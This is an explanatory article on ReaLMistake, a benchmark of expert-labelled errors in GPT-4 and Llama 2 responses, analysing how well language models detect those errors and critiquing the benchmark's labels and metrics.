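# ReaLMistake: a benchmark for testing whether language models can find errors in language models' answers

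## What ReaLMistake contains and what it counts as an error

ReaLMistake is a benchmark that measures how well large language models can find errors in text that language models wrote. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on text and writes answers to written requests, and a benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers. ReaLMistake contains 900 responses to three kinds of requests. GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, wrote 420 of them, and Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta, wrote the other 480. For each response, an expert recorded whether it contains an error and, if so, what kind of error it is and why it counts as one.

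*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, by Kamoi, Das and colleagues, introduced ReaLMistake in April 2024 and was presented later that year at COLM, a conference on language models. Researchers had already built many systems in which an LLM criticises a response and then rewrites it, but they mostly measured whether the rewritten version was better. Few had checked whether the model had identified the errors correctly, and there was no good collection of realistic errors to check it on. In the paper's tests, the strongest models of the time, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, missed most of the errors in GPT-4's responses on two of the three tasks. All twelve models tested did much worse than human experts.

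An error detector here is a model that receives a request and a response and decides whether the response contains an error. Recall is the share of faulty responses that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are faulty. Suppose six of ten responses are faulty, and the detector flags three, two of which are faulty. Its recall is 2/6, or about 33%, and its precision is 2/3, or about 67%. Neither number means much alone, because a detector that flags all ten responses without checking them gets 100% recall and 60% precision.

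### Objective errors

These scores are reliable only if the labels are accurate. Kamoi and colleagues therefore limited the benchmark to objective errors, which trained people can label yes or no with high agreement. By contrast, they note, summaries are commonly judged on whether they kept the important points of the source, and two careful readers can disagree about that without either being wrong. Some researchers avoid this problem by asking people which of two responses is better. That works for ranking models, but the better response may still contain errors.

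Another way to get clean labels is to pick very simple tasks. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, did this with BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 model wrote for five puzzle-like tasks. In an example from one task, the model has to sort the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" alphabetically. It drops "hypochlorite" in the fourth step, though the word reappears in the final answer, which is correct. Annotators need no expertise to see this mistake, and their agreement on word sorting was 0.979 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

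The tasks are simple, but the models of 2023 often failed at them. GPT-4, the best of those models, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases. Newer models do far better. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, reached 64.3% on word sorting, compared with 35.0% for GPT-4, and between 83% and 92% on the other four tasks.

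What bothered Kamoi and colleagues about word sorting was that it has little practical value, so mistakes there may not resemble the mistakes that matter to users. They wanted errors about as clear-cut as a dropped word, in work closer to what people use LLMs for. They settled on four criteria, which follow the ingredients of a response:

- Reasoning correctness: the reasoning in the response has to be logically valid.
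- Instruction-following: the response has to meet the requirements that the request states explicitly.
- Context-faithfulness: the response has to stick to the source material in the request and not ignore any part of it.
- Parameterized knowledge: the response has to be factually correct, when the model has only what it learned in training to go on and cannot look anything up.

The criteria sort errors into kinds. For the yes-or-no label, the detectors were given a simpler rule, under which a response is faulty if it breaks even one instruction or requirement in the request, however good the rest is. This rule is compatible with the criteria because the requests are detailed. For instance, one task's instructions say that the reasoning must contain no factual errors, so a false statement also breaks an instruction.

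### Building the three tasks

ReaLMistake needed tasks that GPT-4 would often get wrong but that people could check in a few minutes. Grade-school arithmetic was already too easy for the models, and specialist questions and very long documents would have been too hard for the annotators. The tasks therefore target known weaknesses of the models, such as following several requirements at once or noticing a small mistake in a text, and each is built from an existing dataset.

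In MathGen, the model has to write a math word problem that meets given requirements and then solve it. The requirements are based on problems from AQuA, a set of 100,000 algebra problems with worked solutions that Wang Ling and colleagues introduced in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017). Kamoi and colleagues had GPT-4 describe properties of an AQuA problem, such as the concept involved, a phrase in the text or the operations in the solution. A script identified the types of number (integers, fractions and so on). They then used two to four of these properties as the requirements for a new problem.

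In FgFactV (fine-grained fact verification), the model checks a claim against evidence. The data comes from *WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), a dataset by the same lead author that pairs Wikipedia sentences with the web articles they cite. ReaLMistake shortens the articles and instructs the model to check every piece of information in the sentence, giving line numbers for whatever supports it. One claim is that the rugby player Mick Adams was born in Widnes, England, and died aged 65 in Tamworth, Australia. The evidence is a BBC page on his death, which gives his age and describes him as a former Widnes captain but contains nothing on where he was born or died. GPT-4 took the Widnes line as proof of his birthplace, skipped his age, and concluded that it was unclear whether the claim was supported. The expert marked all three points as wrong, since the instructions call for "not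 supported" whenever any part of a claim is missing from the evidence.

In the third task, AnsCls (answerability classification), the model is supposed to notice a problem with a question and call it unanswerable. The questions come from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 113,000 questions that take several Wikipedia articles to answer. ReaLMistake leaves out the articles, so that the model must rely on memory, and alters the questions to try to make them unanswerable. For a third of the cases, GPT-4 added a detail containing a wrong number, and for another third, a detail with some other factual mistake. The remaining questions have an assumed date early enough that the answer might still lie in the future. One question asks in which era the Norwegian composed "for whom the Grieg crater on Mars is named". GPT-4 answered that Edvard Grieg was a Romantic composer,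 which is true, but the response counts as an error because the crater is on Mercury.

Each task has 140 responses from GPT-4 and 160 from Llama 2. The table gives Kamoi and colleagues' figures for the percentage of responses with each kind of error. One response can have several kinds.

| Task | GPT-4: reasoning | GPT-4: instructions | GPT-4: context | GPT-4: knowledge | GPT-4: any error | Llama 2: any error |
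|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathGen | 25.0 | 57.1 | – | – | 62.1 | 80.0 |
| FgFactV | 25.7 | 5.7 | 45.0 | – | 62.9 | 80.6 |
| AnsCls | 22.1 | 8.6 | – | 40.7 | 62.1 | 81.2 |

About 62% of GPT-4's responses in ReaLMistake contain errors, as do about 80% of Llama 2's. The authors designed the tasks to cause errors, so these rates don't show how often GPT-4 was wrong in ordinary use. A detector that flags every response in the GPT-4 half would therefore have a precision of about 62%.

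### The labels

Fourteen faculty members and graduate students annotated the responses. They worked from nine pages of instructions and practised on at least five difficult cases per task, with feedback, until the organisers were satisfied that they understood the rules. This training took about two weeks. One person then labelled each response and a second verified the label. The work took about 90 hours, or six minutes per response. Annotators could also mark a case as "not sure", for example because the mistake was too minor or the request itself was invalid. The authors dropped those cases, along with responses whose errors fell outside the four criteria. They dropped only 3.8% of cases, and take the low figure as a sign that the tasks can be judged objectively.

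That is some evidence, though having a second person verify a label is not the same as having them label from scratch. In a better test, the authors had experts do the detection task themselves on a sample of 210 responses. The experts matched the benchmark's labels about 88% of the time on GPT-4's MathGen and AnsCls responses, and at least 94% of the time on the other four sets. This agreement is high, but the experts still differed from the labels on roughly one GPT-4 response in eight for two of the three tasks. A MathGen example from the paper gives an idea of how such disagreements can arise.

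### Marla's 32 laps

The request in this example starts with general requirements. The problem must have a unique answer and no unnecessary information, the solution must not include any approximation, and so on. Four specific requirements follow:

- The problem requires an understanding of relative speed and time on a circular track.
- The text of the problem contains the words "Marla completes 32 laps around the track per hour".
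- Solving it takes a division and a rounding to the nearest whole number.
- As for types of number, the solution "should include" integers, fractions, and numbers with one and with two decimal places (the request has these as a list in square brackets), and no others.

GPT-4 wrote a problem about how many kilometres Marla covers in 2.5 hours if she runs 32 laps an hour on a 400-metre track. The solution correctly multiplies 32 by 400 to get 12,800 metres an hour, converts this to 12.8 kilometres an hour, and multiplies by 2.5 to get 32 kilometres. The expert still marked the response as an instruction-following error because the problem does not involve relative speed, nothing is rounded to the nearest whole number, and the solution has no numbers with two decimal places.

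The complaint about relative speed is valid, because relative speed requires two moving things and only Marla is moving. The complaint about rounding is also accurate, but the request looks inconsistent, because rounding to the nearest whole number is an approximation on any ordinary reading and the general requirements forbid approximations. A model that did what the expert wanted could have been faulted for approximating instead.

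The complaint about decimal places depends on the expert's reading of "should include" to mean that every type of number on the list has to appear. But the list could just as well be of permitted types, particularly as the same sentence rules out all others. Claude 3 Opus, as a detector, read it in roughly this way and passed the response, which the authors counted as a mistake. The wording probably arose because the script recorded which types of number occurred in the original AQuA problem, and this record then became a requirement for the new one.

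The experts also do not seem to have applied the strict reading consistently. GPT-4's solution has no fractions, which is another breach on that reading, but the expert did not list it. Llama 2's response to the same request has no fractions and no numbers with two decimal places, and it contains 0.0133, which breaks the requirement on both readings. The expert's explanation lists other faults but does not mention number types. The labels may still be right, since an explanation need not list every error.

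None of this changes the verdict for Marla, since the missing relative speed is enough to decide it. But it could matter elsewhere, because 63.2% of MathGen requests specify the types of number in the solution, and instruction-following is by far the most common kind of error in GPT-4's MathGen responses. Where number types are the only possible error, the label depends on how the requirement is read. It is unclear how many such cases there are.

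FgFactV has a similar weakness. The crowd workers whom Kamoi and colleagues hired for WiCE judged whether an article supported a claim fully, partly or not at all, and their agreement was only 0.62 on the alpha scale, compared with 0.979 for word sorting. To make these judgments more consistent, ReaLMistake merged "partly supported" into "not supported", gave more detailed instructions and used trained experts. But the error categories seem less reliable than the yes-or-no labels. In the Mick Adams case, the annotation guide would class the skipped age and the misread Widnes line as context-faithfulness errors, but the expert filed the response under instruction-following and reasoning.

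"Objective" in ReaLMistake is therefore best understood to mean that people who share the same training agree on what counts as an error. The authors hold that the requests define the task well enough without the nine pages of instructions, and this is probably true for most responses. But a detector sees only the request, the response and a short prompt, so on a requirement like the one about number types, it can reach a defensible reading that the benchmark scores as a miss.

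### Realistic errors

The authors also call the errors realistic, and in one sense they plainly are, because GPT-4 and Llama 2 made them while attempting the task. Some earlier datasets instead contain mistakes that researchers told a model to make.

The requests seem less realistic. A teacher might well ask an LLM for a word problem about speed on a circular track, but it is hard to imagine one who also insists on rounding, forbids approximation and specifies four types of number. GPT-4 wrote most of the MathGen requirements by describing existing problems. The authors argue that the choice of model has little influence at this step, because GPT-4 only had to retrieve information from the problem it was given. That seems right about bias towards one model, but it doesn't make the requirements any more like a real user's.

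In AnsCls, GPT-4 also made up many of the false details that the responding model had to catch. People do put false assumptions into their questions, but they tend to do so because they are confused about something relevant to what they want to know. The planet a crater is on has no bearing on when Grieg composed, and many users would have been content with GPT-4's answer. That answer counts as an error because the request contains an explicit instruction to treat any question with incorrect information as unanswerable.

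FgFactV comes closest to real use. Its claims are sentences that Wikipedia editors wrote, its evidence comes from the pages they cited, and people want such claims checked against their sources. The sample is still somewhat selective, because WiCE, the dataset that supplies the claims, excludes those that an older model could easily confirm, as well as very simple and very long ones. It keeps 16.3% of the original claims.

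## How many errors the models found

In February and March 2024, Kamoi and colleagues tested twelve models as error detectors on ReaLMistake. Seven were open models, including Llama 2 70B. The others were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of GPT-4, from June 2023 (0613) and January 2024 (0125). All twelve are long outdated, so the scores show what models could do in early 2024. The older GPT-4 also wrote the answers in the GPT-4 half of the benchmark, so it was checking its own answers there.

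Each model was given a request and a response, with no worked examples, and had to give an explanation and then a verdict. Each model's scores are averaged over four versions of the prompt, which differ slightly in wording and in the order of the two possible verdicts. The table gives recall and precision in percent on GPT-4's responses. The experts judged only about 35 responses per task.

| Detector | MathGen: recall | MathGen: precision | FgFactV: recall | FgFactV: precision | AnsCls: recall | AnsCls: precision |
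|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125 | 59.5 | 88.9 | 11.9 | 95.0 | 12.6 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 48.0 | 94.4 | 6.8 | 100.0 | 11.5 | 79.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35.9 | 94.9 | 38.6 | 78.2 | 26.4 | 74.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 75.3 | 73.0 | 83.2 | 62.4 | 79.3 | 65.2 |
| Experts | 81.8 | 100.0 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 86.4 | 95.0 |

GPT-4-0125 found more than half of the errors on MathGen but only about one in eight on the other two tasks. When it flagged a response on those two tasks, it was usually right. Claude 3 Opus's detection rate varied less across the tasks, but it missed over 60% of the errors on each.

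Llama 2 70B is the weakest of the four models but has the highest recall, because it flags many responses almost regardless of whether they contain errors. About 62% of GPT-4's responses contain errors, so a detector that flagged them at random would have a precision of about 62%. Llama 2 70B's precision was no better than that on FgFactV and only slightly better on AnsCls.

The GPT-4 detectors did much better on Llama 2's responses than on GPT-4's. GPT-4-0125 found 86.9% of the errors on MathGen, 54.8% on FgFactV and 62.1% on AnsCls, with precision above 92% on all three. Although Llama 2 is the weaker model, its errors were not easier for every detector to find. Claude 3 Opus improved only on MathGen, where its recall was 72.7%, and fell to 32.6% on FgFactV and 13.3% on AnsCls. On AnsCls, for reasons that are unclear, nine of the twelve detectors caught a smaller share of Llama 2's errors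 than of GPT-4's.

### What a detector can score without reading anything

To compare detectors on a single number, the authors used F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. GPT-4-0613 had perfect precision on FgFactV, for example, but its F1 there was 12.7%.

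The paper compares these scores with a random baseline that flags each response with a probability equal to the error rate. GPT-4's MathGen responses have an error rate of 62.1%, so the baseline would flag 62.1% of both the faulty and the correct responses, and its recall, precision and F1 would all be 62.1%. When checking GPT-4's responses on FgFactV and AnsCls, only the two Llama 2 models beat this baseline.

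A detector that always answers "error" does better than the random one. Its F1 on GPT-4's responses is 2 × 0.621 × 1 / (0.621 + 1), or about 77%, which is calculated here from the paper's error rates and doesn't appear in the paper. None of the twelve models reached that score on any of the three tasks. GPT-4-0125 came closest, with 70.9% on MathGen. On Llama 2's responses, about 80% of which contain errors, the same detector gets about 89%, and the only higher score is GPT-4-0125's 90.8% on MathGen.

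So a detector that ignored the responses would have ranked first by F1 in almost every comparison. This is partly due to the models, but it is also a good reason not to rank detectors by F1 on a benchmark where most responses are faulty.

### Skill and willingness to flag

A detector's recall, the share of errors it catches, depends on both its ability to tell faulty responses from correct ones and how readily it labels uncertain cases as errors.

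Balanced accuracy largely separates a detector's ability to find errors from its tendency to flag responses. It is the average of recall (the share of incorrect responses that the detector flags) and the share of correct responses that it leaves unflagged. A detector that flags every response scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Flagging nothing also gives 50%, and flagging at random averages 50% at any flagging rate.

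The paper doesn't report balanced accuracy either, but it can be calculated from the reported accuracy, which is the share of all verdicts that match the labels. AnsCls has 140 responses from GPT-4, 87 faulty and 53 correct. The calculation for two very different detectors follows. The counts are not whole numbers because the scores are averages over four prompts.

| AnsCls, GPT-4's responses | GPT-4-0613 | Llama 2 70B |
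|---|---|---|
| Recall | 11.5% | 79.3% |
| Faulty responses flagged, out of 87 | 10.0 | 69.0 |
| Accuracy | 43.2% | 59.6% |
| Right verdicts, out of 140 | 60.5 | 83.4 |
| Correct responses left unflagged, out of 53 | 50.5 | 14.4 |
| The same as a share | 95% | 27% |
| Balanced accuracy | 53% | 53% |

Llama 2 70B caught about seven times as many errors as the other model, but it also flagged almost three quarters of the correct responses. By this measure the two models were equally bad at distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones, and differed in how often they flagged responses.

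The same calculation gives different results on MathGen, where GPT-4-0125 reaches 73%, GPT-4-0613 72%, Claude 3 Opus 66% and Llama 2 70B 53%. The stronger models could detect some of the errors there. On FgFactV and AnsCls, none of the twelve models reaches 60% on GPT-4's responses. The best are Claude 3 Opus with 59% on FgFactV and Gemini 1.0 Pro with 58% on AnsCls. Low recall on these two tasks was therefore at least partly due to an inability to detect the errors, since flagging more responses would mostly have added false alarms.

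Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) make the general case for this measure in *Balanced Accuracy*. They point out that F1 ignores the correct responses that a detector rightly doesn't flag, and that it changes with the error rate even if the detector stays the same. The detector that always answers "error" is an extreme case, since its F1 rises from 77% to 89% between the two halves of ReaLMistake only because one half has a higher error rate.

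Their main argument concerns people who use a detector to compare models. Suppose that a share *x* of a model's responses is faulty. The detector will then flag this share of them:

recall × *x* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *x*)

The false-alarm rate is the share of correct responses that the detector flags. When a detector is used to compare two models' error rates, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by the detector's recall minus its false-alarm rate. For GPT-4-0613 on AnsCls, recall is 11.5% and the false-alarm rate is about 5%, so the multiplier is roughly 0.07. Two models whose error rates differ by 30 percentage points would appear to differ by about two. The multiplier for Llama 2 70B is about the same, despite its much higher recall. The paper recommends balanced accuracy because it ranks detectors in the same order as this multiplier.

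The argument assumes that a detector has the same recall and false-alarm rate for every model it judges. The authors acknowledge that this assumption can fail, and it fails badly in ReaLMistake. By the arithmetic above, GPT-4-0125 flagged about 9% of GPT-4's AnsCls responses and about 51% of Llama 2's, while the true error rates are 62% and 81%. It ranked the two models correctly but more than doubled the gap between their error rates.

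Two detectors with equal balanced accuracy can still differ in how useful their flags are. GPT-4-0613's flags on AnsCls were right about 80% of the time, though there were only about a dozen of them. A flag from Llama 2 70B was only weak evidence of an error. Collot and colleagues recommend looking at the separate error rates as well as balanced accuracy.

### Whether stronger models miss more

Kamoi and colleagues claim that stronger models detect errors with higher precision but lower recall. On their conference poster, they describe the strong models as "conservative about detecting mistakes". They measured strength mainly by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

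The results support the part of the claim about precision fairly well. On GPT-4's responses, the correlation between a model's rating and its precision was 0.77 for MathGen, 0.72 for FgFactV and 0.64 for AnsCls. The correlation was also positive for all three tasks on Llama 2's responses.

The evidence on recall is much more mixed and clearly supports the claim in two of six cases. On GPT-4's responses, recall's correlation with the rating was −0.66 for FgFactV and −0.67 for AnsCls, but close to zero (0.12) for MathGen. On Llama 2's MathGen responses it was 0.67, so the stronger models found more errors there. The other two correlations were negative but not statistically significant.

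Comparisons between models from the same developer give mixed evidence on whether stronger models have lower recall. Qwen 1.5 72B had far lower recall than the smaller Qwen 1.5 14B on all three tasks with GPT-4's responses. But GPT-4-0125 had higher recall than the older GPT-4-0613 on all three, and Llama 2 70B had higher recall than Llama 2 13B on two.

A more likely explanation is that the stronger models flagged a response only when they detected an error in it. On MathGen they often did, so their recall stayed relatively high. On FgFactV and AnsCls they mostly did not, and some of the weaker models had higher recall because they flagged responses more readily. That would produce the negative correlations even if the stronger models were no worse at recognising errors.

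### The same tendency in later models

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tendency not to flag errors in newer models. The researchers asked 14 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged whether the feedback from all 14 was valid. Experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models, so the researchers could check those verdicts.

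Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A model at 96% and 25% would have a balanced accuracy of only about 60%. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any model. Its balanced accuracy was about 69%, so it flagged more feedback and was also somewhat better at telling valid feedback from invalid. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 models.

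These results are easy to miss because only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right more than 92% of the time. ReaLMistake has the opposite problem, because its high error rate raises the scores of detectors that always answer "error".

The study also gives little evidence that stronger models necessarily catch fewer errors. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the project page from AICET, the team's university centre, reports only that high Arena ratings "do not predict good judgement". However, the study covers one kind of task, and feedback is harder to judge than a single claim because it can correctly diagnose a bug and still suggest a bad fix.

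Other work suggests that the tendency to accept is common but not universal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of models that check answers during training, cites a model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of math problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. It also cites AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models on grammar errors in 30 languages and found that they mostly let ungrammatical sentences pass. Linguists wrote these sentences and selected them to be hard for models, so the scores are weak evidence of how models handle ordinary text.

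The trade-off between missed errors and false alarms also persists. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on checking legal citations. They did very well on the easy cases, but on hard cases from court opinions, recall ranged from 36.5% to 60.6%. GPT-5.4's recall on these hard cases rose from 48.5% to 59.8% at high reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.6 had the fewest false alarms but found fewer of the hard errors than two smaller Claude models.

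### The comparison with experts

Kamoi and colleagues report that human experts averaged an F1 of 95.7% across both halves of the benchmark, far above any model. The experts were almost perfect on Llama 2's responses and scored 92.0% on GPT-4's.

The samples are also small. The percentages imply that each of the three samples of GPT-4's responses contained 22 faulty ones, so the experts' recall of 81.8% on MathGen means they caught 18. The 95% confidence interval for that recall runs from about 61% to 93%. GPT-4-0125's recall of 59.5% is just below that range, so the gap in recall on MathGen may be fairly small. Sample size can't explain the difference on the other two tasks, where GPT-4-0125 found about one error in eight and the experts found at least 19 of 22.

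A bigger problem is that the experts and the models worked under different conditions. The experts had completed the two-week training, while the models had a short prompt. The annotation guide for AnsCls also told people to check every piece of information in the question against Wikipedia or another reliable source, but the models had no way to look anything up.

An annotator can find out in a minute that the Grieg crater is on Mercury, not Mars. As detectors, GPT-4-0125, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen 1.5 72B all repeated that the crater is on Mars and judged that the response to the question about it had no errors. Reading the response more carefully would not have helped a model that didn't know where the crater is.

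Two weaker models did flag the response, but for bad reasons. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, objected that the response did not mention the assumed date given in the request. Llama 2 70B complained, among other things, that the question treats the composing of the music, a future event, as if it were in the past. Neither noticed the crater, but both verdicts count towards recall, so recall on AnsCls includes some errors that the models did not identify.

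About two thirds of GPT-4's faulty AnsCls responses contain some kind of knowledge error, so this task partly compares people who had an encyclopedia with models that didn't. The result is still relevant to anyone who relies on a model's memory to check facts, but it doesn't show that the models were worse than people at judging a response when both have the same information.

FgFactV is a fairer test in this respect, because the request contains all the evidence and tells the model not to use anything else. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain why GPT-4-0125 found only 11.9% of the errors in GPT-4's responses, compared with 95.5% for the experts. Part of the reason may be that a response counts as faulty if it skips any part of the claim, even when its conclusion is correct. A detector that mainly checked the conclusion would pass such responses. In the Mick Adams example, where the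 conclusion was wrong, four of the five detectors whose output the paper prints flagged the response. The paper doesn't break recall down by type of error, so it is hard to know how many missed errors were skipped details and how many were misreadings of the evidence.

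## Whether the explanations were right and whether detection could be improved

A detector can be right that a response contains an error but wrong about what the error is, as two detectors were with the question about the Grieg crater. This matters most when someone uses the explanation to correct the response.

Another example is the FgFactV response about Mick Adams, which includes an unsupported birthplace, skips his age and reaches the wrong conclusion. GPT-4-0125, Claude 3 Opus, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B all flagged it, but all four accepted the claim that the BBC page gave his birthplace, and none mentioned his age. Qwen 1.5 72B also accepted the birthplace claim, and it passed the response.

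The four detectors' comments on the conclusion were also partly wrong. Three correctly indicated that it should be "not supported". However, GPT-4-0125 criticised the response for stating that the evidence doesn't give the place of death, and then made the same point itself. Claude 3 Opus objected that the response's final sentence broke the instructions, and then listed that sentence among the permitted endings. Llama 2 70B wrote that the evidence contains nothing about Adams's death, although the page is a report of his death. Mixtral wrote that the claim could still be true because nothing contradicted it, which is irrelevant under the task's rules. Kamoi and colleagues classified all four as correct verdicts with wrong reasoning. Revising the response with this feedback could have fixed the conclusion but would have left the false birthplace in.

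### The manual analysis

The authors read 300 explanations that GPT-4-0125, Claude 3 Opus and three open models gave for 20 of GPT-4's responses per task. They recorded whether each verdict was right and whether the reasoning was correct, incomplete, wrong or missing.

GPT-4-0125 and Claude 3 Opus gave relatively good explanations, though they still made mistakes, especially on MathGen. The open models often gave wrong reasons for correct verdicts. They also reported nonexistent errors in correct responses, which lowered their precision. On their poster, Kamoi and colleagues say that LLM detectors in general often give wrong explanations for correct verdicts, but in the paper they say this only about the open models.

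The result for GPT-4-0125 is weak evidence that it explains errors correctly, because it would have caught very few errors in the sample. About 12 of 20 sampled responses would be faulty, and at its usual recall GPT-4-0125 would have flagged only one or two of them on FgFactV and AnsCls.

The classification also seems to contain at least one mistake. Llama 2 70B flagged the response about Marla's laps because it miscalculated the distance as 3.2 kilometres instead of 32. The paper lists this as a wrong verdict with wrong reasoning, but the verdict matched the expert's label.

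### The wording and order of the prompt

The four prompts behind the main scores combine two wordings with two orders of the possible verdicts. One wording asks the model to "detect errors in the model response", and the other asks it to evaluate the response's quality and decide whether it is valid. Both use the same definition of an error. Asking for errors raised recall by an average of 16.9 points across the twelve models and three tasks. The effect varied a lot (standard deviation 20.3 points) and was small for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

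The wording had no consistent effect on precision, so for the weaker models the change may mostly have made them readier to flag.

The order of the verdicts in the prompt also affected recall, by an average of 16.0 points with the "detect errors" wording and 27.2 points with the other. The paper is inconsistent about the direction. Recall is higher with the "error" option first according to the main text, but with "no error" first according to an appendix caption. The same caption says that more errors are missed with "no error" first, which would mean lower recall. The two passages also use the labels A and B for opposite orders. Both of the printed A prompts put the "error" option first, so A is the label for that order.

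The paper's other results support the main text's claim that putting "error" first raises recall. The paper gives separate recall figures for prompt 1-A, which asks for errors and puts "error" first, for three models on three tasks. All nine figures are higher than the same model's average over the four prompts, by about 18 points on average. Some of this gap is due to the prompt's wording. Based on the paper's averages, prompt 1-A should be about 16 points above the four-prompt average if putting "error" first raises recall, and almost level with it if that order lowers recall. The 18-point gap fits the first case much better. The models probably did favour the option they saw first, though these figures don't prove it because they cover only three of the twelve models and 50 responses per task.

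### Three attempts to improve detection

Kamoi and colleagues then tried three popular methods for improving LLMs' answers. The first was self-consistency, which means asking a model the same thing several times and taking the most common answer. They compared a single verdict with the majority of five verdicts sampled with some randomness. The table gives recall in percent on 50 of GPT-4's responses per task.

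| Detector | MathGen: one verdict | MathGen: five | FgFactV: one verdict | FgFactV: five | AnsCls: one verdict | AnsCls: five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 58.6 | 58.6 | 90.3 | 83.9 | 35.7 | 39.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96.6 | 96.6 | 61.3 | 54.8 | 42.9 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4-0125 | 65.5 | 75.9 | 12.9 | 16.1 | 14.3 | 10.7 |

Recall rose in three of the nine comparisons, fell in four and stayed the same in two. The only notable gain was by GPT-4-0125 on MathGen, where precision also rose, from 86.4% to 91.7%. Judging from the percentages, it caught 22 of 29 errors instead of 19. The authors mark this gain as significant only at the 10% level, and with nine comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result. The gain could still be real, because MathGen is the task where GPT-4-0125 had some ability to detect errors.

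The second method was a majority vote over twelve verdicts, from Llama 2 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen 1.5 72B with four prompts each. On GPT-4's responses, the vote's recall was 25.3% on MathGen, 28.4% on FgFactV and 17.2% on AnsCls. These rates were far below Llama 2 70B's and only slightly above those of Qwen 1.5 72B, the most cautious of the three. Llama 2 70B had only four of the twelve votes, so it couldn't flag a response without votes from the other models. On Llama 2's AnsCls responses, the vote caught one of 130 errors. The models also had little skill to combine, since the vote's precision on GPT-4's FgFactV and AnsCls responses was no better than that of random flagging.

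Finally, the authors added instructions to the prompt for the model to read the request and the response carefully, check every requirement and explain its finding on each, and only then choose a verdict. The results differed widely between models. On GPT-4's responses, Claude 3 Opus gained 19.5 points of recall on MathGen but lost 31.8 on FgFactV, and Gemini 1.0 Pro lost between 25 and 47 points on every task. GPT-4-0125's recall changed by less than five points on each task. Outputs counted as valid only if they contained fixed phrases such as "contains an error", so some of the large drops may come from models that didn't use the required wording.

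The authors' conclusion that none of the methods improves error detection holds in general, but the checking steps did seem to help some models. Qwen 1.5 72B gained 19.3 points of recall and 9.5 points of precision on GPT-4's FgFactV responses, and its F1 did not fall on any of the six sets of responses.

### Errors that repeat

Taking a majority of five verdicts helps only if the detector is right more often than not about the response it is judging. If it has a 60% chance of flagging a particular faulty response each time, a majority of five will flag it about 68% of the time. If the chance is 13%, the majority will flag it only about 2% of the time.

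Voting raised GPT-4-0125's recall on FgFactV slightly, from 12.9% with one verdict to 16.1%. If the model had had the same 13% chance of catching each error, voting would have reduced its recall to about 2%. This suggests that it caught a few of the errors almost every time and missed most of the others almost every time, so asking again doesn't help it find those.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied a similar problem in answers to trivia and science questions. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model gives an answer with the same meaning in all 15 further samples. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their errors.

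The researchers then tested several ways of detecting the two kinds of error. They scored each one by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, where 0.5 is chance. One common method samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings vary. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.88 for inconsistent errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones. The low score was almost inevitable, since the method treats agreement as a sign of correctness. Asking the model whether its own answer was true, which is closer to what ReaLMistake tests, scored 0.76 for inconsistent errors and 0.63 for self-consistent ones.

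The researchers' remedy uses a second model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. The researchers had the second model read the first model's answer and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the second model's internal activations. They combined its score with that of a similar probe on the first model. This improved detection of self-consistent errors in every setting they tested. When the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the other, AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10.

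The gain may come more from the second model than from the combination. In one comparison, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 0.874, and adding the probe on the first model, Qwen2.5 7B, raised the score only to 0.879. The method also requires labelled training data and access to a model's internals, so most users of commercial chatbots couldn't apply it.

It is also unclear how well a second model would do on ReaLMistake, because different models sometimes made the same mistake. All five detectors accepted a false birthplace for Adams, and three of them, from three different developers, repeated the false claim that the Grieg crater is on Mars. The detectors were reading responses that already contained these errors, which may have made them more likely to accept the false statements. By contrast, Tan and colleagues measured the 9.6% overlap on questions that each model answered independently.

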